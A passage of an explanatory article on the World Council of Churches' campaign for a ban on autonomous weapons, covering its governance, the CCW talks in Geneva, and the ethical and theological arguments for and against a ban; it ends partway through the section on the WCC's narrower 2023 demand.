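# The World Council of Churches' advocacy for a ban on autonomous weapons

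## The World Council of Churches, autonomous weapons and the Geneva talks

The World Council of Churches (WCC), based in Geneva, is a worldwide fellowship of Protestant, Orthodox, Anglican and other churches. Since its 2013 assembly in Busan, South Korea, it has called for a ban on autonomous weapons, meaning weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Governments discuss these weapons in Geneva under a 1980 arms treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), and met there in November 2026 to decide what to do about them. The WCC has no vote in those talks, so it can only try to persuade its member churches and then, with or without their support, the diplomats.

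### How the council takes a position

The WCC dates from 1948. It now has 356 member churches with more than half a billion Christians, according to its annual review, *Walking Toward Unity* (2026). Most of the founding churches were European or North American. The WCC says most of its members are now in Africa, Asia, the Caribbean, Latin America, the Middle East and the Pacific. Its members also include the China Christian Council and churches in the United States and across Europe, so they live under governments that want quite different things from the Geneva talks.

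The Roman Catholic Church is not a member of the WCC, so a pope's statements about weapons are not WCC policy, even where the pope and the WCC agree. The Church has worked with the WCC through a Joint Working Group for sixty years and sent an adviser to the WCC's central committee in 2025, according to *Catholic Church participates in WCC Central Committee Meeting in Johannesburg* (2025), a notice from the Vatican's Dicastery for Promoting Christian Unity.

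Three bodies make that policy under the constitution and rules of the World Council of Churches (2023). The highest is the assembly, which ordinarily meets every eight years. Each member church elects at least one delegate to it, and the delegates set overall policy and choose a central committee to carry it out. The central committee has 158 members and meets every two years, according to the World Council of Churches' *Central Committee, June 2025*. It elects the general secretary, who runs the staff, and twenty of its own members to an executive committee, which also includes the central committee's officers and ordinarily meets twice a year. All three bodies try to decide by consensus. Members hold up an orange card to show warmth towards a proposal and a blue one to show coolness.

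Several WCC bodies can issue texts on weapons, so it is worth checking which one issued a given text. The assembly and the central committee can speak on any subject. Between central committee meetings, the executive committee or the general secretary alone can also do so, provided the text does not contradict established policy. The normal route, set out in the *Supplement to the WCC Rules* (2023), is slower. A member church or a WCC commission makes a proposal, staff research it and consult, the central committee receives the draft in advance, and a public issues committee finalises it for adoption as a "statement" or a "minute".

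None of this binds a member church. Under its constitution, the WCC "shall not legislate for the churches", and under its rules the authority of its public statements lies "only in the weight which they carry by their own truth and wisdom". Members do have a duty to respond when the central committee calls for study or action, but a church can disagree with a WCC call for a ban and remain a member. The figure of half a billion Christians therefore counts everyone in the member churches, whether or not they support a ban or have heard of one.

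### The commission that deals with governments

The WCC does most of its work on weapons through its Commission of the Churches on International Affairs (CCIA). Church leaders created the commission in 1946, before the WCC existed, to give the churches a working relationship with the United Nations, and it became part of the WCC two years later. The United Nations (1999) listed disarmament among the commission's aims, along with human rights, religious liberty and the development of international law. The commission now has 35 members, nominated by churches and regional church bodies, and usually meets once a year, according to Blueprints of Hope, a history project at Utrecht University.

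The CCIA advises the governing bodies, which make the decisions. Under the World Council of Churches' *By-laws of the Commission of the Churches on International Affairs (CCIA)* (2014), it answers to the central committee. In urgent cases it may issue its own statement with the approval of the central committee's moderator and the general secretary, but it must make clear that the text commits neither the WCC nor any member church.

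Its officers described their work in the World Council of Churches' *Engagement in international affairs has enabled churches to take a firm stand* (2021). Frank Chikane, a South African pastor and its moderator at the time, spoke of helping Christians "formulate the Christian mind on world issues" and bringing that mind to bear on them. Emily Welty, the vice moderator, gave more practical examples, saying that WCC people at UN conferences on nuclear weapons present statements, work with diplomats and other organisations, and hold prayers. Welty also said that officials who disagree with the churches still agree to meet them because of the churches' moral role. This is an insider's view, and getting a meeting is much easier than changing a government's position.

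The CCIA has held consultative status with the UN's Economic and Social Council on the WCC's behalf since 1969, but treaty conferences have their own rules. The United Nations' *Draft Rules of Procedure of the Third Review Conference* (2006), written for an earlier CCW conference, allowed non-governmental organisations to attend public meetings and submit papers on matters they knew well, at their own expense. To speak in the plenary, they needed an invitation from the chair and the approval of the meeting. Working groups, as a general rule, met in private.

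How much those rules allow is still in dispute. At a preparatory meeting in 2026, Russia's delegate argued that the chapter on observers gives non-governmental bodies no automatic right to speak, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* (2026). Russia would accept the rules for that meeting only on the understanding that such bodies kept to their areas of expertise and did not accuse any state. It also asked for states to speak before observers, which the chair said was already long-standing practice.

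The WCC's formal contribution to a session consists of a paper and, if the meeting allows one, a speech late in the debate. The rest of its work there takes place outside the formal proceedings. In August 2024, for example, it hosted an interfaith panel for about 40 people during a week of expert talks on autonomous weapons. The speakers included a Nigerian member of the CCIA.

### One attack in four steps

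The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation most closely associated with the laws of war, defines autonomous weapons as those that "select and apply force to targets without human intervention". This definition appears in its June 2026 paper, *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons*. The important part is that the weapon, rather than a person, selects the target.

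Suppose an army wants to stop enemy armoured vehicles from using a road. First, a camera or radar detects something moving. A person or machine then identifies it as an armoured vehicle and not a bus. The next step is to decide whether to strike this vehicle at this moment, which depends on whether the crew is trying to surrender, whether civilians are beside the road, and whether the target is worth the harm a strike would do to them. The final step is the strike itself. Three kinds of military technology divide these steps differently between people and machines.

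| Step | Remotely piloted drone | Decision-support system | Autonomous weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Operator watches a video feed | Software searches images and other data | The weapon's own sensors |
| Identify | Operator | Software proposes, a person checks | Software, by matching sensor data to a stored target profile |
| Decide | Operator or commander | A person accepts or rejects the proposal | No person considers this particular target |
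| Strike | Operator fires | People order and carry out the attack | The weapon fires when the match succeeds |

A drone is easy to distinguish from an autonomous weapon. It looks like a robot because nobody is on board, but a person chooses the target and fires from a distance.

People also make decisions when the weapon is autonomous. Someone writes the target profile, and a commander chooses the area and time and launches the weapon. But they don't look at the vehicle before it is hit. They decide beforehand what category of objects to attack, and the weapon applies that decision to whatever it encounters, so no one is in a position to notice if a bus resembles the profile closely enough. The ICRC therefore objects that users of such weapons will probably not know who or what they will hit, or when and where.

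Because the weapon is defined by its function, it does not have to use artificial intelligence. A crude sensor with a simple trigger rule could qualify, though the ICRC argues that adding AI makes the results much harder to predict. A change of software could also move the same aircraft from the first column to the last, so a treaty that listed forbidden drone models would not address the function that defines the weapon.

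The middle column causes the most argument. Varella (2024) reported an exchange about it in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*, written for Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that monitors the talks. Palestine's delegation blamed the large number of civilian deaths in Gaza mainly on the widespread use of Israeli targeting systems such as Lavender. Israel's delegation replied that Israel used no AI system that chooses targets autonomously, and that people identified the targets. If a person does approve each target, the systems count as decision support, and a ban on autonomous weapons would not cover them, regardless of the number of deaths.

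But approval can mean an hour's study or a few seconds' glance at a screen. When the review is that brief, the two kinds of system differ less in practice, though they remain formally distinct. Many campaigners and some governments therefore ask for "meaningful human control", which requires people to understand a weapon, supervise it and answer for the force it uses. This requirement covers more than the definition does, but it is harder to turn into law because someone has to decide how much control is enough.

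### The treaty and the consensus rule

The CCW is a short general treaty covering membership and procedure, with five separate agreements, or protocols, attached to it that contain the prohibitions. The protocols deal with fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after fighting. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) counted 126 member states in July 2023.

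The Arms Control Association's *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) At a Glance* explains that a state joining the convention must accept at least two of its protocols. Each protocol binds only the states that ratify it. By UNODA's count, 109 of the 126 states parties had accepted the protocol on blinding lasers and 97 had accepted the one on explosive remnants of war. Even if the talks produced a protocol on autonomous weapons, any government could therefore stay out of it.

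The favorite precedent among supporters of a new treaty is the laser protocol, which states adopted in 1995, before anyone had used the weapon. It is the standard example of a pre-emptive ban. The comparison is limited because a blinding laser is one device with one purpose, whereas autonomy is a capability that engineers can add to many kinds of weapon. The timing also differs. The ICRC cites the laser ban as proof that early action works, but it also states that autonomous weapons are already a reality. In 2026 it hoped for action before they became widespread, a more modest goal than action before they existed.

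Under the treaty, any member state may propose a new protocol. In December 2016, member states agreed to set up a Group of Governmental Experts to do the preparatory work on autonomous weapons, and it has met since 2017. The group first produced eleven principles, adopted in 2018 and 2019, which reaffirm that the laws of war apply to these weapons. Later its chair began to keep a "rolling text", a draft of possible rules that changes as governments comment on it. The group can refine this text for years without creating any law. Only the member states together can open negotiations on a protocol, and their main occasion for doing so is the Review Conference, which they hold every five years. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5* (2025) gave the dates of the seventh conference as 16 to 20 November 2026.

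Member states decide by consensus at every one of these stages, which in practice means that nobody objects. The chair reads out a proposal and, if no state objects, declares it adopted. At the preparatory meeting in 2026, the chair said, "I see no objections. It is so decided." A single state can block a decision without support from any other state.

The rule also covers small matters. In November 2024, Varella reported, Russia would not confirm the rules of procedure for the annual meeting without new limits on what observers could say. Austria, Canada, Germany, the United States and others rejected the limits. The dispute took up almost the whole first day, and the three-day meeting had to go ahead as an informal discussion.

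Campaigners have largely lost patience with the consensus rule. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 10, No. 11* called consensus "a definitive constraint on reaching agreement". There is also a serious case for the rule, because a treaty that the big military powers reject will not restrain their weapons, and a veto gives them a reason to keep negotiating. In 2024, states including China, India, Israel and the United States called the CCW the right or most appropriate forum. Brazil granted that having all the major players present was an advantage, but would not accept it as an excuse for "indefinite delays". Governments that give up on consensus can go to the UN General Assembly, where a majority can pass a resolution. Such a resolution is not binding by itself, but it can start a process that leads to a treaty.

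### Ban, regulation and declaration

Outside pressure on the talks comes largely from Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations that began in April 2013 as the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. It wants new international law that keeps the use of force under human control. The WCC has belonged to the coalition since 2019. In CCW meetings the coalition speaks as an observer, on the same terms as the WCC.

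People on all sides use the word "ban" loosely, but a ban forbids a weapon outright, while a regulation permits it within limits. Either can be part of a treaty that legally binds the states that join. A political declaration, whatever it contains, is a public promise that a government can break without breaking any law. At a 2024 meeting, Australia and Israel supported one such declaration, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI, which the United States had launched. Russia argued at the same meeting that existing law already covers autonomous weapons and needs no adapting.

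Many governments and the ICRC want a treaty that combines prohibition with regulation. The ICRC writes that "the aim is not to ban all autonomous weapons". Under its two-tier proposal, states would prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot predict and those that target people directly. For other autonomous weapons, they would limit the types of target, the area, duration and scale of use, and the situations in which forces may use them.

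A warship gun that shoots down incoming missiles without waiting for an operator selects and attacks targets by itself, so a total ban on autonomous weapons would outlaw it. The ICRC's proposal could allow it, within limits, because it fires at missiles over open sea. Both the ban and the ICRC's proposal would prohibit a small drone that hunts people. Under a declaration, each government would decide for itself what to do about either weapon.

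## 2013 to 2018: the call for a ban and the first appeals in Geneva

The WCC's assembly called for a ban in November 2013, in one clause of a five-page statement that also dealt with domestic violence, climate change and fair trade. Earlier that year, Christof Heyns, a South African jurist who reported to the UN on unlawful killings, had called for a moratorium on building autonomous weapons in a report that Morley (2015), in *Debate on Autonomous Weapons Resumes*, credits with starting the discussion among governments.

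### The clause from Busan

The World Council of Churches' *Statement on the Way of Just Peace* (2013) ends with six requests to governments. "Just peace" is the WCC's name for its approach to war and violence, which makes building peace with justice the churches' task. The fourth request is to support "a pre-emptive ban on drones and other robotic weapons systems" that can "select and strike targets without human intervention" when they run in fully autonomous mode. The first three are for binding cuts in greenhouse gases, a ban on nuclear weapons, and the destruction of remaining chemical weapons and cluster munitions. The last two are for shifting military budgets to humanitarian needs and ratifying the Arms Trade Treaty.

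The assembly asked for less on autonomous weapons than on nuclear weapons. It wanted governments to "negotiate and establish" a nuclear ban, but only to declare their support for a ban on robotic weapons. It also gave the WCC work on nuclear weapons and the arms trade, but none on autonomous weapons. It gave no reasons specific to autonomous weapons, so a member church that wanted to raise the matter with its own government had no argument to support the demand.

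The word "drones" in the clause is easy to misread. The condition at the end limits it to drones in fully autonomous mode, which excludes any aircraft that a pilot steers from the ground. The WCC addressed those aircraft three months later.

### Drones with a person at the controls

In February 2014 the WCC's executive committee met at Bossey in Switzerland and condemned drone strikes "by any country". The full text, printed in Independent Catholic News' *World churches condemn use of drones* (2014), is mostly about American strikes in Pakistan since 2004. The committee objected that the strikes violated the right to life by killing innocent people, and that the United States carried them out in Pakistan without its consent. It wanted states to publish the legal basis for their use of drones and to stop transferring drones that could be used for serious violations of the law. It also wanted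 the United States to compensate the families of people killed unlawfully.

All of these complaints concern human decisions. A ban on autonomous weapons would not have stopped a strike in which an operator chose the target, and the point about Pakistan's consent would apply equally to a crewed bomber. The committee also warned that the United States, Israel, Russia and the United Kingdom were moving towards "full combat autonomy" for machines, but it made no request about this and did not repeat the call from Busan.

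The two positions are compatible, since one can think human judgement necessary without thinking it sufficient, but they are a little awkward together. The WCC would soon tell diplomats that a person must make the decision to kill, yet anyone who believed that machines might do better could have cited the WCC's own list of wrongs that had followed from people making that decision.

### The interfaith declaration

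A declaration from outside the WCC supplied the reasons missing from the Busan clause. PAX, a Dutch peace organisation, drew it up with Pax Christi International, a Catholic peace movement, and they launched it at the CCW in Geneva on 13 November 2014. According to PAX (2014), it had more than 70 signatories by then. In spring 2015, shortly before the next meeting in Geneva, the WCC asked national and local religious leaders to sign it.

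Jonathan Frerichs, who worked on disarmament for the WCC, said that its member churches had "pledged to tell their governments" to ban autonomous weapons before anyone made them. His account goes further than the Busan statement, which addresses its clause on these weapons to governments and commits the churches themselves to a ban only on weapons of mass destruction.

By 12 May 2015 PAX's list included Desmond Tutu, the Latin Patriarch of Jerusalem, the Chaldean Patriarch in Iraq, the Lutheran Archbishop of Uppsala and Vakhtang Kipshidze of the Russian Orthodox Church. A rabbi from The Hague, a Buddhist monk in Geneva and the head of a Muslim foundation in London had also signed, though the list was overwhelmingly Christian. The organisations on the list included the Lutheran World Federation, the national councils of churches of India and the United States, and the WCC's CCIA, through its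 director, Peter Prove.

PAX's *Interfaith Declaration in Support of a Ban on Fully Autonomous Weapons* calls on governments to work towards a ban on developing, producing and using the weapons. The signatories accepted that such weapons did not yet exist, so their practical objections were predictions. They made five arguments:

- **Civilians and combatants.** The laws of war allow attacks on fighters and forbid attacks on civilians, a rule called distinction. The signatories held that autonomous weapons would be "unable to distinguish properly" between the two and would not understand people's motives and intentions.
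- **Proportionality.** An attacker must also weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military gain. The signatories did not believe that a machine could make sound judgements of this kind in the confusion of a battle.
- **The accountability gap.** When a weapon kills civilians, nobody will answer for it. A robot has no moral agency and prison means nothing to it, and the signatories said that the law could not reach the programmer, the manufacturer or the commander either.
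- **A lower threshold for war.** Leaders will go to war more readily if machines take the risks that their own soldiers would have run, while the danger to civilians grows.
- **Human dignity.** "A decision with such grave consequences should never be made by a machine."

### Arkin's objection

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, made the best-known case against the first two arguments. The US Army helped to fund the work. His *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* starts with the behaviour of soldiers, who kill civilians out of revenge, fear, frustration or confusion about their orders, and have continued to do so through some 150 years of humanitarian law.

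Arkin argues that a robot has no need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until the target is certain, while a frightened soldier might shoot first. It does not get angry, and it can combine data from more sensors than a person can follow. It also need not share the common human tendency under stress to read new information as confirming existing beliefs, which Arkin mentions as a likely reason why an American warship, the USS Vincennes, shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. If robots ever spared civilians better than soldiers do, using them might become a moral duty.

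Arkin was open about how much depended on this condition. His laboratory had built a prototype but tested it only in simulation. Nobody had solved the problem of recognising targets in the field, or wounded soldiers who were out of the fight. Arkin expected success "not soon and not easily", and at first only in narrow settings. In a later article he gave examples such as clearing rooms, countering snipers and guarding the demilitarised zone in Korea.

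The WCC's 2015 appeal also mentioned armed robots on South Korea's border, with a human operator in overall control. Few civilians have reason to enter that fortified strip, so a machine that fired by itself there would have an easier task than in a city, although it might still shoot a defector. The signatories' prediction therefore fits some places much better than others, and it has to be checked again for each new generation of machines.

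The WCC has since tried to make an argument that advances in engineering could not answer. The World Council of Churches' *WCC general secretary address at the Religions for Peace 2026 International Council* (2026) claims that machines can never acquire the moral reasoning and empathy that such decisions need. Arkin would answer that a robot does not need the full moral faculties of a human being, because in his view it only has to break the laws of war less often than soldiers do.

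Proportionality is a harder problem for Arkin. A better sensor can count the people near a target, but the target's military value depends on the commander's plan and may change within the hour. Limiting robots to narrow missions helps, mainly because a person then makes most of the judgement in advance.

More accurate machines would reduce the danger to civilians, but they would also make attacking less risky for the side that owns them, and the signatories feared that this temptation would lower the threshold for war. Remotely piloted drones already keep the attacker's soldiers out of danger, so this objection applies to much modern weaponry, not just autonomous weapons.

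In practice Arkin and the churches were closer than this suggests. Arkin supported the moratorium that Heyns had proposed, to last until the technology met international standards, and was "not averse" to an outright ban. But he thought a ban premature and probably unenforceable, and recalled that Pope Innocent II had banned the crossbow in 1139. They disagreed mainly about what should happen once a machine met those standards. Since a ban would remain in force after a moratorium had ended, its supporters need at least one argument that applies even to weapons that meet the standards.

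### Who answers for a mistake

The declaration overstates the accountability gap. Governments replied that people and states stay responsible whatever weapon they use. In November 2017 the CCW's expert group concluded that states remain responsible for deploying any new weapon, according to Digital Watch's *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems concludes first meeting*. Arkin agreed that a human must always bear responsibility, and thought that scientists, industrialists and policymakers could be liable as well as commanders and soldiers.

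This is a good reply in many cases. A commander who sends a weapon into a crowded street, knowing that it confuses buses with tanks, is to blame for what follows, so there is no gap. But if the weapon passed its tests, the commander chose a quiet road, and the software misidentified a bus in weather that nobody had tested it in, a criminal court might not find anyone to hold responsible, because it generally needs a person who meant the harm or was reckless about it. The state may still owe compensation.

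There is therefore a gap in responsibility, but it is narrower than the signatories described, and ordinary weapons that malfunction can produce something similar. In a theological review, *The ethical debate about the use of autonomous weapon systems*, Engelhardt and Kessler (2024) found no agreement on whether the gap exists or is unusual. Some supporters of the weapons expect onboard recorders to close it. A recorder would help investigators establish what happened, but there would still be no one to blame if everyone had acted with reasonable care.

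### The argument that does not depend on the machine

The signatories' remaining objection is about dignity. It would apply even to a weapon that hit only lawful targets and harmed fewer civilians than any human unit, because it concerns who decides. José Henríquez, the secretary general of Pax Christi International, said shortly before the launch that the issue was what people want to use technology for, whatever it may be capable of. Sparrow (2016) makes a philosophical version of the argument in *Robots and respect*. Sparrow grants that the case for autonomous targeting in restricted settings is stronger than critics had admitted, but still finds such targeting wrong on grounds of respect that do not depend on the number of casualties.

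The declaration does not mention that, if Arkin is right, a ban would lead to the deaths of some civilians who would have survived if autonomous weapons had been used. Engelhardt and Kessler, one of whom spent decades developing missile and air defence systems, find this unacceptable and put the right to life above dignity. They also point to the lack of any criteria for killing with dignity in war. It is hard to say why being killed by an artillery shell would be more dignified than being killed by a robot. They quote Sharkey, a critic of autonomous weapons, who for similar reasons advises other opponents not to rely on dignity alone.

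The signatories made practical arguments alongside the one from dignity, which made sense politically, since a diplomat who is unmoved by the sacredness of life may well care about civilian casualties. But the practical arguments support a ban only as long as their predictions hold. The case for keeping a ban however good the machines become rests mostly on dignity, and the WCC later had to make that case in theological terms.

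### From informal meetings to an expert group

The second informal meeting on the subject, for which the WCC had been collecting signatures, took place from 13 to 17 April 2015, with 88 countries taking part. Morley reported that Cuba, Ecuador, the Holy See and Pakistan wanted a ban. Sweden suggested that interested states share information. Michael Meier, who led the American delegation, wanted to improve understanding before anyone tried to decide on outcomes.

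The WCC had said its representatives would attend the 2015 CCW Meeting of Experts, but they do not seem to have spoken in the general debate. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2015 CCW Meeting of Experts* (2015) lists six campaign groups among the speakers, including PAX and Human Rights Watch, but not the WCC. Morley says the same six groups called for prohibition.

Prove spoke for the WCC at the Review Conference in December 2016. He addressed the first day's debate next to last, after more than fifty governments, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the Fifth CCW Review Conference* (2016). By the WCC's account, Prove told the delegates that the weapons and the speed of technical change "demand new legal regulation, and swiftly". He said the weapons' attraction seemed to be the chance to kill efficiently "under a cloak of comfortable anonymity", and that nobody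 could, in law or in good conscience, "outsource to a machine the judgment, the responsibility and the accountability" for taking a life.

Prove's version of the accountability argument was better than the declaration's. The signatories had said that responsibility would disappear, but his point, that no one is entitled to give it away, remains true even if a court can always find a commander to convict.

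This conference created the Group of Governmental Experts and gave it ten days of meetings in 2017. The WCC had pressed for the group and for plans for a ban, but got only the group. Prove's speech can have had little to do with this, because the idea of a group already had wide support at a preparatory meeting in September (Roele, 2016, *From killer robots to incendiary weapons*). The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots was hopeful, since earlier expert groups had led to new protocols (*Formal talks should lead to killer robots ban*, 2016). It counted 19 states in favour of a ban, five of them new supporters, and noted that China had for the first time seen a need for a new international instrument.

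The WCC was hardly visible in the formal talks once they began. The United Nations' *Final report* (2017) lists it among the organisations at the CCW's annual meeting in November 2017, but not among the speakers. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2017 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2017) and *Statements from the 2018 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) do not list it as a speaker either. PAX and Pax Christi International took part in the 2018 sessions, but the WCC is not on the UN's list of participants. Its staff may have met diplomats elsewhere, but others spoke for a ban in the formal debates of those two years.

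Support for a ban kept growing, and the campaign listed 26 states in support after the April 2018 session (Wareham, 2018, *Report on Activities*). The list now included China, though its delegation told campaigners that it wanted to ban only the use of fully autonomous weapons, not their development or production. The interfaith declaration covers all three. France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States rejected any negotiation of new law, and about two dozen other states, most of them European, saw no need for it yet.

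In August the group agreed on the first ten of its eleven principles, listed in the United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018). One is that accountability "cannot be transferred to machines", which is very close to what Prove had said in 2016, though nothing indicates that the group took it from the WCC. Another, closer to Arkin's view, is that states should consider how the new technologies might help in "upholding compliance" with humanitarian law. The group recorded proposals for a binding treaty, for a political declaration and for more discussion of existing law, as well as the view that no further legal measures were needed, but did not choose between them.

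## 2019 to 2024: joining Stop Killer Robots and making the theological case

The WCC joined Stop Killer Robots in 2019, after other organisations had spent two years arguing in Geneva for a ban. The WCC reports that its executive committee adopted a minute that November calling on member churches to press their governments for an international ban. The Busan assembly had asked governments for a ban but had not asked the churches to do anything about it.

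The committee also used stronger language than the assembly. Sight Magazine's *World Council of Churches calls for an end to statelessness* reported that it called the weapons "fundamentally objectionable and unconscionable" and wanted a pre-emptive ban. But in the same week the committee also issued texts on stateless people, the war in Syria, crises in South America and American policy on Israeli settlements, and few churches have the staff to lobby on all of those at once.

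### A plea and a campaign guide

In February 2021 the WCC issued a joint plea with Pax Christi Northern California and Soka Gakkai International, a Buddhist organisation. In passages printed by Ekklesia (2021), they asked for an "urgent and firm rejection" of fully autonomous weapons. They also raised two concerns missing from the interfaith declaration's main arguments. The first was bias. Software that learns from large amounts of data tends to repeat the prejudices in it, so its mistakes would harm vulnerable people most. The second was use outside war, by police and border guards or in an insurrection. The CCW deals with armed conflict, so even a successful protocol would not cover ordinary policing.

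Soka Gakkai International's *Joint Interfaith Statement on Killer Robots* (2021) lists 38 organisations that had endorsed the plea by July 2021. Most were peace and justice groups. Only a few, such as the Mexican Communion of Reformed and Presbyterian Churches, were churches, whereas patriarchs and archbishops had signed the earlier declaration.

That year the WCC also published *Killer Robots*, a free 22-page campaign guide for congregations, in six languages. Jennifer Philpot-Nissen, who works on human rights and disarmament for the WCC, wrote the guide, which introduces churches to the subject and encourages Christians to press decision-makers for a pre-emptive ban. Christopher Cocksworth, then the Anglican Bishop of Coventry, wrote the foreword. The United Church of Canada quotes his description of the weapons as "a futile and sinister attempt to sanitize war".

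According to the same Canadian article, the weapons "already exist"; it cites reports that Israel, Russia, South Korea and Turkey had deployed weapons with autonomous capabilities. Whether those weapons were fully autonomous depends on the definition. Still, it is awkward to recommend a pre-emptive ban on weapons that armies may already have, and governments are more reluctant to give up weapons they have paid for than ones nobody has built.

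The executive committee still kept the old wording in November 2022, at its first meeting after the WCC's assembly in Karlsruhe. The statement it adopted on new technologies again appealed for a pre-emptive ban on developing fully autonomous weapons. Christian Telegraph's *WCC statement urges that “technologies are placed at the service of people”* reports that the committee also covered other issues, including disinformation on social media and courts working with outdated laws. The committee asked churches to learn enough about these technologies to take part in public debate.

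### From the image of God to a ban

Both the plea and the later statements appeal to the "inalienable dignity of the human person". That phrase does not explain where dignity comes from, or why a machine that kills violates it when a rifle does not. Cocksworth gives a fuller account in The Living Church's *AI — Not Made in the Image & Likeness of God*.

The theological case begins with Genesis, where God makes human beings in his own image. Cocksworth takes this to include the ability to reason and to judge a particular case, seeing the whole situation and remaining free to show mercy. Cocksworth argues that a machine only computes, and distinguishes this "reckoning" from the "judgment" that people can exercise. The distinction comes from the theologian Nicole Kunkel, who draws on the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith. Cocksworth writes that confusing the two, and crediting a machine with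 human qualities, is "only one step away from idolatry".

The next step in the argument is the sanctity of life, which Christian, Muslim, Buddhist and Bahá'í speakers all treated as common ground at the WCC's panel in Geneva in August 2024. Kolade Fadahunsi, a Methodist minister from Nigeria and a member of the CCIA, cited the commandment "You shall not kill". But the commandment alone counts against a soldier with a rifle as much as against a robot. That is enough for a Christian pacifist, who objects to both, but anyone who thinks that soldiers may sometimes kill needs a further reason to oppose autonomous weapons in particular.

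Fadahunsi asked who "is responsible to carry this sin" when a machine kills and no human controls it. This is the accountability gap in religious terms. Fadahunsi had just said that murderers sin gravely, as do "those who cooperate voluntarily", which answers the question fairly well. The people who design, buy and launch such a weapon all cooperate voluntarily, so if the killing is a sin, they all carry it.

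Cocksworth's version is harder to answer because it holds even if someone still bears the guilt. Cocksworth argues that human beings are called to make judgements for which others, and finally God, can hold them to account. Handing that calling to something that is not human is, on this view, wrong in itself and damages the people who do it. Prove had made much the same point to diplomats in 2016.

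There is also an objection within theology. Engelhardt and Kessler think autonomous weapons might protect lives. If they are right, a commander who refuses to use one and shells a village with ordinary artillery instead must also answer for the resulting deaths. Responsibility alone therefore does not settle the matter, and Cocksworth's argument needs the stronger premise that some decisions are wrong to delegate even when doing so would save lives.

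### Will machines never be conscious?

In May 2023 the WCC and fourteen other organisations declared, in a text published by the WCC, that machines "will never have human consciousness or awareness" and will never feel "empathy, compassion, love and hate". They added that many scientists working on AI largely agree, but named none. The WCC's general secretary made a similar claim in 2026.

The claim that machines will never be conscious can be read as a prediction about technology or as a statement of faith, depending on what consciousness is. If consciousness arises from the way a brain processes information, engineers might one day reproduce it, and the claim could turn out to be wrong. If it requires a soul or a special act of creation, no machine built by people will have it, and no experiment could show otherwise. The signatories rely on both readings, since they call the claim a "faith-based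 conviction" and then cite scientists in its support. A diplomat who does not share their faith can consider it only as a prediction about technology.

Later in 2023 the WCC's central committee asked churches to use their theological schools to study AI and "its implications for human self-understanding", according to the WCC's *WCC expresses concern over unregulated development of AI*. This request is slightly at odds with a confident "never", though one can hold a conviction and still want to study it.

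Even if machines lack emotions, that alone does not justify a ban. An artillery shell has no empathy either, but nobody objects to shells on that ground, because a person decides where to fire them. A machine's lack of feeling matters only when the machine makes such judgments, so the real objection is to letting it make them. The list of missing emotions also includes hate, and Arkin would count its absence as an advantage.

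If somebody built a machine that felt compassion and understood what surrender means, Cocksworth's contrast between reckoning and judgement would be much weaker. Fadahunsi's question might also have a new answer, since such a machine could perhaps bear guilt. The argument that people must not give away the decision to kill would still stand, but it would be harder to defend, because commanders already delegate killing to soldiers and a machine with a conscience would be rather like a soldier. To exclude the machine, Cocksworth would have to say that this responsibility belongs only to human beings, as bearers of God's image, which a secular government has no particular reason to accept.

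The case for a treaty now needs only the claim that the machines armies can buy today have no moral judgement that anyone should trust with a life. That claim supports a ban only until the machines change, which is a drawback for the churches. The claim that machines can never have such judgement would support a permanent ban.

Some religious arguments avoid the problem. Craig Hesketh makes a Catholic argument of this kind in *The Neanderthal and the Terminator*, published by Independent Catholic News in November 2026. Hesketh separates technical reason, which concerns what people *can* do, from moral reason, which concerns what they *may* do, and gives moral reason final authority. On this view the weapons are "as 'merciless' as us" because they carry out our will, so the argument does not depend on what the machine feels. This is a stronger starting point, but it is so general that it would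 apply equally to nuclear weapons. A rule about who selects a target would need further argument.

### Just-war Christians

Christians who accept that some wars are just can argue for a ban more directly. The Gospel Coalition's *Why Christians Should Lead the Ban on Killer Robots*, written for American evangelicals well outside the WCC's usual circles, starts from the just-war tradition that goes back to Augustine. That tradition has rules for going to war, for what follows a war and for the fighting itself, which include discrimination, the moral counterpart of the legal rule against attacking civilians. The article argues that God has given human beings a moral sense with which to tell a threat from an innocent person, that pattern-matching software has none and cannot acquire one, and that armies therefore may not let it choose whom to attack.

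This argument does not depend on the WCC's idea of just peace or treat all killing as suspect, but it therefore has to rely on a claim about what software can do. Arkin's reply to the interfaith declaration applies fully here, and it is strongest where few innocent people could be mistaken for the enemy, as at sea.

The article also quotes a statement of principles on AI in which the Southern Baptist Convention's ethics commission says that lethal action involving AI "must employ human oversight or review". This requirement is weaker than a ban, because a government could meet it by having an officer glance at a screen. The United States could probably say that it already complies. The commission comes closer to Cocksworth's position when it denies that anyone can delegate "moral culpability in war" to AI.

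Cocksworth uses the just-war tradition differently, asking whether the weapons will help or hinder a just peace after the fighting. Illés Katona, a young Hungarian campaigner at the 2024 panel, thought they would hinder it, because people keep some instinct for peace even in war and machines would remove it. This may be true, but Katona offered no evidence, and people also have a desire for revenge.

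### A narrower demand

The May 2023 statement changed what the WCC was asking for. It came out of a meeting in Costa Rica, where several organisations also formed an interfaith group to campaign together. The interfaith declaration had wanted "a comprehensive, pre-emptive ban", in the words of the World Council of Churches' *Religious leaders urge a ban on fully autonomous weapons*, and the executive committee had asked for a pre-emptive ban only six months before. The new text asked for two things:

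- a worldwide ban on autonomous weapons if they "target people or cannot be used with meaningful human control";
- regulation of weapons "with limited autonomy", so that people keep meaningful control over their use of force.

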